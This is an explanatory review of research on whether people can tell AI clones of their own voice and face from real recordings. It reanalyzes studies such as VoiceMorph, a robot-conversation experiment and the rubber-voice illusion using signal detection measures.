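# Whether people can recognize synthetic versions of their own voice and face

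## How clones are made and how recognition is measured

A clone is AI-generated speech, or an AI-generated image or video, that imitates the voice or face of a particular real person. Commercial services can copy a voice from seconds of audio and a face from one photograph, without that person's cooperation. Most research on clones has tested whether strangers can tell them from the real thing. Fewer studies have tested people who should be better at this, namely the voice owner (the person whose voice is cloned) and the friends and relatives who hear that voice in daily life. Their advantage is uncertain because many people find recordings of themselves strange, and because "telling the copy from the original" can refer to several different abilities.

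### From a sample to a clone

To synthesize a particular person's voice, engineers used to have to record the person at length and stitch new sentences together from fragments, or train a separate model for each speaker. According to Sun, Yang and Lyu's *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), this changed around 2018, when systems began to work from a speaker embedding, a list of numbers a model uses to represent how a voice sounds.

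A neural network called an encoder produces the list. Engineers train it on speaker verification, the task of checking whether a voice belongs to a given person, until clips of the same speaker produce similar lists and clips of different speakers produce dissimilar ones, regardless of the words spoken. Nobody can read pitch or accent from any single number, but together the numbers place each voice in a space where nearby voices tend to sound alike. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) described each of 220 speakers with 192 such numbers and used them to find each speaker's nearest neighbor, so that listeners in their experiment would have to tell similar voices apart.

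Once the encoder has turned a sample into an embedding, a second network, already trained on many speakers, uses the embedding to predict how any given text would sound in that voice. Its output is often a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy each frequency carries over time. A third component, the vocoder, converts the spectrogram into audible sound. Because nothing needs retraining, a few seconds of audio are enough, and the user can produce a new sentence just by typing it. Some later systems, such as Microsoft's VALL-E, instead break the sample into discrete codes and have a language model continue the sequence, much as a chatbot continues a text. In another method, voice conversion, a different person speaks the words and software replaces that person's voice with the cloned one.

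Cloning loses some of the original voice. According to Sun and colleagues, embeddings capture the melody and emotion of speech only weakly, and background noise in a sample can carry over into the result. Models that minimize their average error also drift toward the average speaker, so the output can sound human and still lack what is particular to one person. A close relative might notice the difference, but a stranger would have no way to.

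Face cloning works much like voice cloning. Many image generators start from random noise and remove it in small steps, guided by a written description, until a picture remains. To keep a particular face, the system also uses a photograph, either as a face embedding (a list of numbers from a network that recognizes faces) or by taking in the picture itself. For video, the photograph supplies the appearance, and the movement comes from a speech recording that drives the lips, footage of another person, or a written instruction. One photograph shows only one angle and one expression, without motion, so the model has to generate the profile, the teeth and the way a smile starts from what it has learned about other people's faces.

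### Is it real, who is it, did they say it

Suppose a parent gets a voice message in which Anna, the children's football coach, seems to say that tomorrow's match is off. The parent makes an authenticity judgment in deciding whether a person spoke the words or a machine generated them, and an identity judgment in deciding whether the voice is Anna's. People can make identity judgments about clones as well as recordings. A third question is whether Anna has called off the match.

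Whether speech is synthetic, whose voice it is, and whether the message is true are separate questions. Suppose Anna has laryngitis and uses a clone of her voice to say that tomorrow's children's match is off. The speech is synthetic, but the voice is hers and the message is true. If a teenager types the same message as a prank, the speech is still synthetic and the voice is still Anna's, but the match is on. A message Anna left last season, forwarded by mistake, is a real recording of her but doesn't apply to tomorrow's match. Anna's sister, who sounds just like her, could leave a message that is neither synthetic nor from Anna.

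A parent cannot tell by listening carefully whether Anna cancelled the match, and has to ring her to find out. Listening experiments can measure only how well people judge whether a voice is authentic and whose voice it is, and someone may do well at one and badly at the other.

### Sensitivity and response bias

In tests of authenticity judgments, people hear real voices and clones and judge whether each is human. Counting correct answers is not enough to measure recognition, because a listener who calls every voice human gets all the real ones right without hearing any difference. Researchers therefore separate sensitivity, which is how well a person tells two kinds of item apart, from response bias, which is a tendency to favor one answer regardless of the item.

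The reasoning comes from signal detection theory. Each clip gives the listener some impression of humanness, stronger for some clips than for others. The impressions from real voices form one bell curve and those from clones form another, and the listener answers "human" whenever an impression passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, while bias depends on where the listener puts the threshold. No one can observe the curves directly, but two percentages are enough to estimate both quantities. The hit rate is the share of real voices that the listener calls human. The false alarm rate is the share of clones that the listener also calls human. Then:

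d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% gives a z of 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1. A listener with 84% hits and 16% false alarms thus has a d′ of about 2, which is good discrimination. Equal hit and false-alarm rates give a d′ of zero, however high they are. The usual measure of bias is the criterion C, which is the average of the two z values with its sign reversed. With hits and false alarms defined this way, a negative C means the listener leans toward answering "human".

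In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) took recordings of 40 speakers and cloned each voice from about four minutes of speech, using a commercial tool from ElevenLabs. They then played one sentence per voice to 50 listeners in Britain, who judged 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones to be human. Since z(0.62) is 0.31 and z(0.58) is 0.20, d′ is about 0.1, and the two bell curves overlap almost completely. The researchers calculated d′ for each listener and averaged the results, which gave 0.10, not reliably different from zero. Their average for C was −0.29.

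The 62% mostly reflects the listeners' tendency to answer "human", since they gave that answer almost as often for the clones. Taken alone, the figure overstates their skill at recognizing real people.

A companion experiment suggests that the listeners were not simply careless. Another 50 people heard the same 40 real recordings, this time mixed with synthetic voices that copied nobody in particular. They judged 81% of the real voices human and only 41% of the synthetic ones, for an average d′ of 1.30. The task was therefore feasible, and clones of real people made it hard. The comparison also shows that raw percentages depend on which other voices are in the test. Listeners judged the same real recordings human 81% of the time in this experiment but only 62% of the time among clones, apparently because convincing clones made people doubt everything they heard. When Lavan and colleagues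 mixed all three kinds of voice in a single test, listeners judged 72% of real voices and 70% of clones human. The average d′ between the two was 0.13, which is statistically detectable but too small to be of much practical use.

### How well people do with strangers' voices

Lavan and colleagues asked only about authenticity, while Barrington and colleagues also tested identity, using a separate group of listeners for each judgment. Their clones also came from ElevenLabs and were made from only two short recordings per speaker.

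In the identity test, 304 people heard pairs of clips with different words and decided whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some of the voices were synthetic. When both clips were real and came from one speaker, the typical listener said "same person" every time. When one clip was real and the other was that speaker's clone, listeners said "same person" about 80% of the time. The typical figure for two real people with similar voices was 11%, so a general tendency to answer "same person" does not explain the result for clones. The clones were still an imperfect match, since only 27% of listeners accepted every pairing of a speaker with a clone, compared with about 59% who accepted every pair of real clips from one speaker.

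Another 300 people heard two examples each of real and AI-generated voices, then judged single clips as one or the other. They correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones. That is a hit rate of 67% and a false alarm rate of 39%, so d′ is about 0.7. Listeners did better than chance, but they mistook about four in ten clones for real voices, which is poor protection against fraudulent calls.

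Differences in the materials probably account for much of the gap between 0.7 here and 0.1 in the other laboratory. Lavan and colleagues used short read sentences, removed breaths and stray noises from all the recordings, and regenerated any clone with an obvious flaw. Barrington and colleagues used recordings that people had made of themselves at a computer, including some spontaneous answers to open questions, and found that longer and unscripted clips were easier to classify. The six clips that every listener classified correctly were all real, and five were unscripted. They contained background noise, mouth clicks and plenty of "um". A real phone call resembles this material more than it resembles a clean sentence from a speech database. However, someone taking a call is not usually listening for fakes, and both teams used cloning tools from about 2024, which have since improved.

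*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the largest set of judgments, 35,532 answers from 1,768 players of an online game. Players heard one clip at a time, chose "real" or "fake", and then learned the correct answer. The fakes came from 138 systems, not all of which were built to clone voices. Compared with a 2021 version of the game, which had 472 players and 13 systems, accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on genuine speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%.

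Müller and Choong conclude that people have not become worse at hearing the traces of synthesis but have grown suspicious of real recordings. The data support the growing suspicion, but the claim that people hear the difference as well as before is harder to accept. From the two pairs of percentages, the formula gives a d′ of about 1.2 for 2021 and 0.9 for 2026, while C moves from zero to about 0.1 in the direction of "fake". So players had also become less able to tell the two kinds of speech apart. Their accuracy on fakes held up because they said "fake" more readily, which also made them misjudge more of the genuine clips.

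Detection rates also varied widely between systems. Players caught 75% to 77% of the fakes from some older or less polished families of models, but only 61% of those from commercial services. For the commercial services alone, d′ works out at about 0.65, close to the figure from Barrington and colleagues.

This trend calls for caution because the players were self-selected and skewed young. Some of the real speech in the newer game came from a collection that did not exist in 2021, so the recordings, rather than public attitudes, may explain part of the fall. The game also showed players the hardest systems more often. Still, the drop of almost nine percentage points on real speech is large, and it is in the same direction as the second-guessing that Lavan and colleagues saw within a single laboratory.

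### Recognizing one's own voice on a recording

None of these listeners knew the speakers. Familiarity from repeated real contact might help, and no one has had more contact with a voice than its owner. But when people speak, they hear their own voice partly through the bones of the skull, so it sounds different to them than to anyone else.

Speakers hear themselves by two routes. Sound leaves the mouth and reaches the ears through the air, as it does for everybody else in the room. Vibration also travels through the bones of the skull, which favor low frequencies, so people hear their own voices as deeper than others do. A recording captures only the sound in the air. The Conversation's *Why do we hate the sound of our own voices* describes the result as thinner and higher pitched, and adds that the mismatch jars because a voice is part of a person's sense of who they are. (Faces have a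 milder version of the problem, since people know their own mostly from mirrors, which reverse it.)

*Auditory traits of "own voice"* (Kimura and Yotsumoto, 2018) tested whether filtering a recording could make it sound more like the voice a speaker hears when talking. Ten Japanese students each compared five versions of a recording of their own voice: the plain one, three with filters from earlier research, and one the student had adjusted until it sounded right. Over 400 comparisons, repeated on a second day, the students chose whichever version sounded more like the voice they hear when speaking. Only two ranked the plain recording first. The other eight preferred an altered version, but not all the same one, and only two of them favored the version they had made themselves. The students' rankings were fairly stable across the two days, so the choices were not random. Each person seems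 to have a reasonably firm idea of their own voice, and no single correction seems to fit everyone.

Voice cloning systems work from recordings, which lack the bone-conducted sound that people hear when they speak. A perfect clone would therefore reproduce the voice that other people hear, and the speaker might find it as odd as any other recording of themselves. A speaker who says "that doesn't sound like me" may be noticing a fault in the clone or only the missing bone-conducted sound.

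A person's own voice can sound odd to them and still be recognizable. In *Listen to yourself! Prioritization of self‐associated and own voice cues*, Kirk and Cunningham (2024) had 90 people learn which of three voices saying "hello", one of them their own, went with the labels "you", "friend" and "stranger", and then judge whether voice and label matched. People responded to their own voice faster and more accurately than to the others, even when the experimenters had assigned it to "friend" or "stranger".

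Xu, Homae and colleagues (2013), in *Acoustic cues for the recognition of self-voice and other-voice*, tested whether people recognize their own recorded voice better than a colleague's. In six groups of five colleagues in Japan, each person heard single words lasting about 0.6 seconds and named which of the five was speaking, so guessing would give 20%. With all frequencies present, people were right about 82% of the time, even though the researchers had shifted the pitch of many clips. They did no better on their own voice than on their colleagues'. An advantage appeared only when the researchers removed everything below roughly 2,300 hertz, which takes away most of what makes speech intelligible. People then correctly named themselves 60% of the time and their colleagues 50%. A lifetime of hearing oneself seems to give people some extra knowledge of their own voice, but they hardly use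 it in ordinary listening.

People make more mistakes with shorter clips. For *Bone conduction facilitates self-other voice discrimination* (2023), Orepic, Kannape and colleagues recruited 52 people who each came with a friend, and recorded everyone saying "ah". Participants who heard half a second of that vowel recognized their own voice 79% of the time. They mistook a friend's voice for their own 17% of the time and a stranger's 13% of the time. By the same formula as before, d′ is about 1.8 against the friend and 1.9 against the stranger. These scores are much higher than any recorded with clones, but participants here were judging identity and every clip was real. Nine of the 52 missed their own voice more than half the time.

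People who often failed to recognize their own voice also tended to mistake the friend's voice for their own, but they showed no reliable tendency to do so with the stranger's. Orepic and colleagues infer that some people confuse a familiar voice with their own because it is familiar, not because the two sound alike.

Before hearing these plain clips, the same participants judged morphs, synthetic voices that blend two people in set proportions. Each morph contained between 15% and 85% of the participant's own voice, and participants said whether it sounded more like themselves or the other person. Their answers followed the true proportions more closely with bone-conduction headphones, which send vibration through the skull, than with ordinary sound. This held whether the other voice was a stranger's or a friend's. The headphones did not help participants tell a friend's voice from a stranger's,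 so bone conduction appears to restore something specific to hearing oneself.

In an earlier experiment with 16 people, though, the benefit disappeared when participants heard a plain recording of their own voice just before the test. Hearing the recording also made the task easier in general. If the result holds up in larger groups, people can quickly learn how their voice sounds to others, and someone who hears recordings of themselves every week may judge a clone quite differently from someone who never does.

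## Asked to judge a clone of one's own voice: the VoiceMorph experiment

Orepic and colleagues tested people on recordings and morphs of their own voices. *VoiceMorph* (Shimizu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a study from the MIT Media Lab, added clones. Its 21 participants heard recordings of themselves, a clone of their own voice, a stranger's voice, and about a hundred blends of the clone and the stranger's voice. After each clip, they rated how much it sounded like them on a scale from 1 to 7.

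### Blending two voices

The researchers recruited 21 native English speakers through a university. Fifteen were women, and the participants' ages ranged from 18 to 64, with an average of 29. Each participant read two sentences from the Rainbow Passage, a text that speech researchers favor for its balanced mix of English sounds, into a studio microphone. The consent form mentioned "manipulated" voices but not cloning.

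Shimizu and colleagues used the commercial service Cartesia to clone each participant's voice from about ten seconds of this speech. They chose it because, unlike ElevenLabs, it let them mix speaker embeddings. They paired each participant with a stranger of the same gender and age range who also had an American accent. The strangers' recordings came from Common Voice, a public collection, and Cartesia cloned their voices too.

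The blending happens in the embeddings, before there is any sound:

C = (1 − α)A + αB

Here A is the list of 192 numbers for the participant's clone, B is the stranger's list, and α is the stranger's share. The software applies the formula to each pair of corresponding numbers. If the first number is 0.2 for the participant and 0.6 for the stranger, a 35% blend starts with 0.65 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.6, which is 0.34. Cartesia then uses the new list to synthesize the sentences in a single voice between the two people's. That voice ranges from the participant's plain clone at 0% to the stranger's at 100%. Raising α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 gave 101 clips per participant.

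The researchers measured how far the finished clips had moved from the participant's voice. As the stranger's share of the blend rose, this distance grew slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again toward the end, so a 35% blend does not necessarily sound 35% like the stranger.

Between the recording and the test, participants watched a video of other people talking, so that the sound of their own reading would not be fresh in their minds. They then put on headphones and heard their own recording 16 times, the stranger's voice 16 times, and the series of blends, all in random order.

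### The ratings

Participants rated their own recordings 6.74 on average and the stranger's voice about 1.5. The plain clone scored 4.36, with a 95% interval from 3.71 to 5.01.

Ratings fell gradually as the stranger's share of the blend grew, although Shimizu and colleagues had predicted that people would suddenly stop hearing themselves at some point. The smoothed average passed 4, the midpoint of the scale, when the stranger's share reached 35.2% (95% interval 31.4 to 38.1). The researchers describe this as the threshold at which people no longer recognize their own voice.

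That reading of the 35.2% is generous, because the figure depends heavily on the Cartesia model of early 2025 and on the choice of 4 as the line between "me" and "not me". The plain clone started only about a third of a point above that midpoint, so a small drop was enough to cross it. The average rating fell by roughly 0.4 points over the first third of the blending and by about 2.5 over the rest. A better clone that started at 6 would have crossed the midpoint much later, even with the same listeners who knew their own voices equally well.

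It also hides differences between people. The researchers' analyses of individual thresholds include only 17 of the 21 participants. Presumably the ratings of the other four never crossed the midpoint, as would happen if someone rated even the plain clone below 4.

### What a rating of 4.36 means

Participants rated the clone of their own voice almost three points higher than a stranger's synthetic voice made with the same system, so the clone carried something that they heard as their own. But they rated it 2.4 points lower than the real recording, so they did not treat the two as equivalent.

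The average does not show how many people recognized the clone as their own voice. Suppose Anna, the football coach, hears her clone and answers 4. She might be unsure who is speaking, or she might be certain the voice is hers but lower her score because it sounds like a machine. She might also think it belongs to another woman who sounds rather like her. That would be an understandable mistake, since strangers in *VIPBench* (2026) thought they were hearing two different people in 41% of cases when a speaker's clone followed the real voice. One VoiceMorph participant described some clips as "another voice, possibly me, but with different intonation", and someone with that impression could easily answer 4.

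The scale mixes the identity judgment with the authenticity judgment, so someone who makes both correctly ("that is a machine doing my voice") has no obvious number to choose. To separate the two, the researchers would have had to ask for each judgment on its own. A d′ also can't be calculated from average ratings, so the result can't be compared with the values of 0.1 and 0.7 that other laboratories found for strangers.

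People probably disagreed a good deal, too. With 21 people, an interval of 3.71 to 5.01 implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so answers of 3 and 6 would both have been ordinary.

### Why the clone was easy to mark down

The rating of 4.36 is based on very few answers. The analysis of the blends includes 2,118 ratings, almost exactly one per person per step, so each participant heard the plain clone about once, compared with 16 times for their own recording.

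Those 16 clips were probably all the same recording. The researchers scored the sound quality of 2,163 different clips, or 103 per person. For each person, 101 of those were blends, which leaves one clip of the stranger and one of the participant. The participant's clip was apparently the reading from which Cartesia made the clone. The video may have weakened people's memory of that reading, but hearing it repeatedly would have refreshed that memory. In the small experiment from Orepic's laboratory, hearing a plain recording of one's own voice just before the test also made the task easier. Some of the 6.74 may reflect people recognizing a particular recording they had made earlier in the session, which is easier than recognizing a voice.

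Participants also had clues unrelated to identity. The only real speech in the test was their own, since even the stranger's voice was synthetic. Anyone who noticed this could answer 7 whenever a clip sounded like an ordinary recording. The real recording was also longer, at about ten seconds, compared with about eight for the synthetic clips of the same sentences.

Sound quality could also have affected the ratings of likeness. Shimizu and colleagues used software to predict how listeners would rate each clip's quality from 1 to 5. The plain clones scored about 2.1, the lowest in the series, while the clips at the stranger's end scored more than 3. The researchers found a correlation of only −0.10 between quality and likeness ratings and concluded that quality was unlikely to matter much. This check is not very reassuring, because quality improved along the series as resemblance to the participant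 declined, so the two influences would partly cancel each other in a correlation across all the clips. Poor sound could have lowered the plain clone's rating without showing up in that correlation.

Nearly all of these flaws tend to widen the gap between the recording and the clone. The gap would probably have been smaller if the clone had been cleaner and spoken at the participant's own pace, and if the recording had come from another day.

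### Age and response times

Shimizu and colleagues also report that older participants accepted more blending before they stopped recognizing themselves, and they suggest that older people may be more vulnerable to manipulated voices. In their model, the threshold rose by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age. The p-value was 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 cutoff, and the 95% interval ran from almost zero to 1.2 points per year.

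The evidence for an age effect is weak. It comes from 17 people, most of them young, so one or two older participants could have produced the slope. The full model, which used age and gender, did not reliably predict thresholds (p = 0.131). Even a real age difference might reflect response bias, if older participants tended to give higher ratings to everything.

The claim about response times is weaker still. On average, people took 1.24 seconds to rate the plain clone, 0.85 for their own recording and a little over 0.9 for the stranger. Shimizu and colleagues conclude that a voice very close to one's own takes more mental effort to judge. But none of the differences remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Timing also began only after the clip ended, when listeners had already had about eight seconds to decide.

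Scores on personality questionnaires did not predict participants' thresholds. There could still be a connection, because the researchers estimated that a study of this size had only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of this kind.

### What people listened for

In interviews afterward, participants talked mostly about prosody, meaning the melody, stress and timing of speech. One, an English teacher, noticed that the "ups and downs" were wrong. Another said the clips emphasized different words, "and when I hear it, I instantly know that it's not me". Several thought the synthetic speech was too fast, and one noticed that it didn't stretch certain syllables the way they do. Three heard a British accent in some clips, although the researchers had picked only strangers with American accents.

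The complaint about speed was clearly correct, given the lengths of the clips. The evidence on intonation is weaker. Shimizu and colleagues found that pitch varied slightly more within a clip as the stranger's share of the blend grew. They take this as support for what participants said, but the blend accounted for only 0.3% of the differences in pitch variation between clips. Participants may still have been right, since such a crude measure could easily miss a stress on the wrong word. They may also have judged the clips on other grounds and come up with the explanation afterward.

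Strangers listen for some of the same things but have much less to compare them with. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of voices in phone scams, listeners judged pacing, pauses, breathing and smoothness against a general idea of how people talk. The researchers had added hesitations and breaths to several of the AI-generated clips, and most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human. It is easier to add an "um" to a clone than to copy which words Anna would stress, and Anna is well placed to notice when the stress is wrong.

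### Tests with other cloning systems

There seems to be no direct replication of VoiceMorph. Sanchez and colleagues' *When Text-to-Speech Speaks in Your Voice* (2026) comes closest to a detection test. Its speakers told real recordings from synthetic versions of their own voices with 87% accuracy, relying mainly on accent and prosody, according to Zhong, Ross and colleagues' *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity* (2026). If they judged clips one at a time and made both kinds of mistake equally often, their d′ was about 2.3. If they picked the real clip out of a pair, which is easier, it was about 1.6. Either figure is far above the 0.7 that Barrington and colleagues' percentages imply for strangers. The two studies used different clones and recordings, so the whole difference can't be attributed to people knowing their own voices, but it is the best sign so far that voice owners have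 an advantage.

The size of the advantage may depend on the speaker's accent. Zhong and colleagues used two recent systems to clone two Scottish and two Australian voices, then asked listeners from the same regions to rate, on a five-point scale, how much each clone and a real recording sounded like the same speaker. The Australian clones averaged between 3.1 and 3.6, and the Scottish clones between 2.2 and 2.7. The listeners were judging other people's voices, but a Scottish speaker would presumably hear the same wrong vowels in a clone of their own. The British accent that some VoiceMorph participants noticed may have been a similar error.

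Software measures of voice similarity did little to predict people's judgments, so for now, finding out whether a clone sounds like its owner requires asking people. Zhong and colleagues found almost no relationship between the listeners' ratings and the distance between speaker embeddings. In VoiceMorph, the distance between two voices in Cartesia's embeddings also did not predict where a participant would stop recognizing the blend, although 17 people are too few to be sure.

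Some people are quite satisfied with clones of their own voice. *CyberSelf* (2026) describes a virtual-reality system in which people talk through their problems with a double of themselves. Its designers tried to make up for the bone-conducted sound missing from recordings. They used a model to estimate what each person would hear through the skull, mixed that into the recording, and cloned the mixture. The 36 participants, all Chinese speakers, rated the result 4.08 out of 5 for similarity to their own voice. That is about three-quarters of the way up the scale, whereas VoiceMorph's 4.36 out of 7 is just over halfway.

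The designers did not test a clone without the bone-conduction step, so the experiment can't show whether that step made a difference. Participants also knew that the voice was meant to be theirs, and they had no stranger's voice or real recording to compare it with. They may have been rating how well the software copied their voice rather than recognizing themselves.

A newer cloning tool does not guarantee that people will like hearing their own cloned voice. In *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten people a daily message of encouragement before exercise, spoken in a clone of their own voice made with ElevenLabs' v3 model. The researchers generated four versions of each message and kept the one that sounded most human and expressive. Many participants still found the messages funny or distracting, perhaps because of the emotional delivery or the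 oddness of getting a pep talk from oneself. The study did not test whether people could tell the clone from a recording.

Whether people like a clone of their own voice may also depend on who or what is speaking with it. In *Your Robot, My Voice*, Kuch, Heisler and colleagues (2025) tested whether a robot was more likable when it spoke with a clone of the listener's voice than with either of two other voices.

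## Not told that the voice is one's own: the robot experiment

The participants in VoiceMorph knew that every question was about their own voice, but Kuch and colleagues didn't tell theirs that they would hear a clone of it. They recruited 50 people aged 18 to 38 at a university. Each had three short conversations with a robot, which used a clone of that person's voice in one of them. Only five people recognized their voice before anyone raised the subject, but 38 picked the right one once they knew that one of the three voices was a clone of their own.

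### Three conversations

The robot was a head on a table, with lips that moved in time with its speech and a face that was not clearly male or female. At the start, each participant read five German sentences into a microphone. The researchers said that the recording would help "prepare the interaction" and that the robot would use different voices they had developed. While the participant filled in a form, an experimenter cloned the voice with XTTSv2, a model that needs only a short sample, and regenerated any line with a serious fault.

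The participant and the robot then performed the same scripted dialogue three times, playing two colleagues preparing for a meeting. The robot used a different voice each time, in random order. One was the clone, one was a voice that earlier research had matched to the robot's looks, and one was meant to sound unlike the participant's, mainly in gender. For this last voice, participants with deep, male-sounding voices heard a distinctly female voice, and the rest heard a distinctly male one.

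Afterward the researchers replayed all three voices and asked participants whether they had recognized one as a clone of their own. Eight said yes, and seven of them identified the right one. Once everyone knew that there was a clone, 38 chose it, six chose the voice designed for the robot, one chose the contrasting voice and five were unsure. Since only eight people had said yes earlier, at least 30 of the 42 who had said no now chose the clone.

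The count of five who noticed unprompted is the least reliable of these figures. Participants seem to have described the voices in writing only at the end of the session, so the count may depend on what they remembered noticing.

### Why so few people noticed

The clones may not have been very good. When Kuch and colleagues tested XTTSv2 on six German speakers, the average similarity between the embeddings of the cloned and real voices ranged from 0.66 to 0.80 depending on the speaker, where 1 is a perfect match. Naturalness scores ranged from 2.62 to 3.41 out of 5. These scores are a poor guide to what people hear. Barrington and colleagues asked other listeners whether their clones resembled the real speakers, but nobody did this for the robot experiment. Some participants may therefore have failed to recognize clones that their friends wouldn't have recognized either.

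Poor quality can't be the whole explanation, because most people found the clone when they looked for it. During the conversations, they had little reason to look. They had heard that the researchers developed the voices, and they had a harmless explanation for the recording. They also had their own lines to deliver. The voice came from a robot's mouth, and it answered them, which a person's own voice doesn't do.

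Like any recording, the clone also lacked bone-conducted sound. One person who did recognize it mentioned its pitch and emphasis, and called it familiar "but also a bit eerie". Many of the other comments would have suited any pleasant voice. People called the clone polite, natural and easy to understand.

The experiment can't show how often people would mistakenly claim to recognize their own voice, because it had no second group who had three conversations without a clone and then answered the same question. Such mistakes do happen, since one of the eight people who said yes chose the wrong voice.

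### Why so many chose correctly

Participants had three voices to choose from, but in practice they were choosing between two, because hardly anyone would mistake a voice of the opposite gender for their own, and only one person did. Of the 44 people who picked one of the other two voices, 38 were right, compared with the 22 expected from guessing. Guessing among all three voices would produce about 17 correct answers out of 50, but using that figure as the baseline would overstate how well the participants did.

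The result is still clear, but it may not show that people recognized their own voices. A woman in this experiment heard a clearly male voice, a voice designed for a robot of ambiguous gender, and a clone of her own voice. Once she knew that one of them was supposed to be hers, she could have identified it by gender alone. A stricter test would have included clones of other women her age, much as VoiceMorph paired each participant with a similar stranger.

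The low rate of noticing and the high rate of correct choices look contradictory, but the same sensitivity can produce both. In a choice between two items, response bias toward "yes" or "no" drops out, because the listener only has to decide which one sounds more like them. The formula is:

d′ = √2 × z(share correct)

For 38 out of 44, or 86%, z is about 1.1 and d′ is about 1.55. Noticing a clone unprompted is different because the resemblance has to be strong enough to pass a threshold. Seven of 50 people, or 14%, said they had recognized a clone and then identified the right voice. If the typical listener had a d′ of 1.55, a hit rate of 14% would put the threshold about 2.6 standard deviations above the average impression left by other people's voices. A listener with that threshold would mistake somebody else's voice for their own less than once in 200 times.

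The calculation is only an illustration, and the gender clue probably inflates the 1.55. But a very high threshold is sensible in ordinary life, where nearly every voice people hear from an outside source belongs to someone else. If a radio advertisement used a clone of Anna's voice, she might hear it several times without recognizing it, then recognize it as soon as a friend asked whether it was her.

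### Liking a voice without recognizing it

After each conversation, participants rated how likable the robot was on five scales from 1 to 5. The robot averaged 3.61 with the cloned voice, 3.57 with the voice designed for it and 3.18 with the contrasting voice. The first two averages were reliably higher than the third. Kuch and colleagues suggest that a voice similar to the user's makes a robot more likable even before the user notices the similarity.

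People clearly liked the clone without recognizing it. The clone scored 0.43 points higher than the contrasting voice. If the five people who recognized themselves from the start had produced that whole gap, each would have had to rate the clone 4.3 points higher, but the largest difference the scale allows is 4 points.

It is much less certain that participants liked the clone because it resembled them. They liked the voice designed for the robot just as much, though it was not based on any participant. The contrasting voice also differed in how it was made. The researchers used other software and repeatedly picked whichever version sounded most masculine or most feminine. Participants described the result as unnatural and monotonous, so they may have preferred the clone only because the contrasting voice was unpleasant.

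One result does offer some support for the researchers' idea. Participants thought that the clone suited the robot less well than the voice designed for it (averages of 3.00 and 4.00 out of 5), yet they liked the two equally. Similarity to their own voice may have made up for the poorer fit, since *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices* reports that similarity makes human voices more likable. The researchers could have tested this by also having each participant talk to a clone of someone else in the study. Across the group, the same clones would then have served as both "own" and "other", so a difference in quality could not explain the result.

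### Changing how speakers hear their own mood

An earlier experiment provides better evidence that unnoticed changes to a voice can influence people. In *Covert digital manipulation of vocal emotion alter speakers' emotional states* (2016), Aucouturier, Johansson and colleagues had about 100 people read a short story aloud while hearing themselves through headphones. Software made their voices sound happier, sadder or more fearful as they spoke, for example by raising the pitch or adding a slight tremble. According to Science Friday's *The Emotive Power of Voice*, which interviewed Aucouturier, the processing delayed the voice by only about 20 milliseconds.

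Only 16 participants said they could tell that something had changed their voice. The changes were audible, though, since other listeners took the altered speech for natural examples of the intended emotions. *DAVID*, a paper about the voice-changing software, reports that the speakers also did not adjust their speech to compensate.

Their moods did change, however. Participants filled in the same questionnaire about their feelings before and after reading, without knowing it was connected to the story. Those who heard a happier version of their voice reported better moods than people whose voices were unaltered, and those who heard a sadder version reported sadder moods. The altered voices also affected skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal. Aucouturier and colleagues conclude that people partly work out how they feel by listening to themselves, much as they would with somebody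 else.

The researchers excluded the 16 people who had noticed, so recognition can't explain the change in mood. The comparison was also cleaner than in the robot experiment, because everyone heard their own voice and only its emotional tone differed. But these were small changes to real speech that the participants had just produced. The experiment therefore supports the general idea that an unnoticed change in a voice can affect the listener, but it doesn't show that a clone of the listener's own voice has a special effect.

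### Taking a stranger's voice for one's own

In Aucouturier's experiment, people had good reason to assume that the voice in their headphones was theirs, since it spoke when they did. The same assumption can lead people to accept a stranger's voice as their own. *Perceiving a Stranger's Voice as Being One's Own* (Zheng, MacDonald and colleagues, 2011) calls this the "rubber voice" illusion, after the rubber hand illusion, in which a person watches an experimenter stroke a fake hand in time with strokes on their own hidden hand and begins to feel that the fake hand is theirs.

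The researchers recruited 93 women in Canada and analyzed the results of 62. Each woman sat in a soundproof booth and said "day" or "too" 155 times. For the first 20 words, she heard her own voice through headphones. After that, whenever she started to speak, a computer took no more than about ten milliseconds to start playing a recording of another woman saying the same word. Quiet white noise helped mask the sound of her own voice traveling through her skull.

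At five points the women rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with two statements about the voice. Their average rating for the statement that it felt like their own voice never rose above the midpoint, but they did agree that it felt like "a modified version of my voice". Then, for five words in a row, the computer played the stranger saying "page" or "test" instead of the word the woman had spoken. Agreement that it felt like a modified version of their voice fell well below the midpoint, although the stranger's voice was the same as before.

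The stranger's voice was clearly different from the participants' own. Ten women who had gone through a pilot version of the experiment later heard pairs of recordings of the same word, one in their own voice and one in the stranger's, and all ten identified their own voice every time. So people may accept a stranger's voice as a version of their own if they hear it at the right moment, even when they can tell the two apart perfectly in a direct comparison.

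The illusion was limited, since the women did not think they were hearing their ordinary voice. The idea of a "modified version" came from the questionnaire, and some may have agreed with it because it was the most sensible explanation for hearing an odd voice whenever they spoke.

Their pitch is harder to explain in this way. When saying "day", 39 of the 62 moved toward the stranger's pitch, nine moved away from it and 14 did not change reliably. The shift persisted after the mismatched words had broken the illusion. Zheng and colleagues infer that people use the sound of their speech both to recognize themselves and to control their voice, and that these two uses are partly separate.

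A newer test found a weaker illusion. In *Rubber voice illusion exposed neural correlates of voice perception and vocal adaptation* (Welp, Hildelbrandt and colleagues, 2026), 60 German speakers said simple syllables while hearing either themselves or a stranger. When the stranger's syllable matched theirs, 19 agreed at least slightly with "It was my voice" and 30 with "It was a modified version of my voice". The average rating for the second statement was almost exactly neutral.

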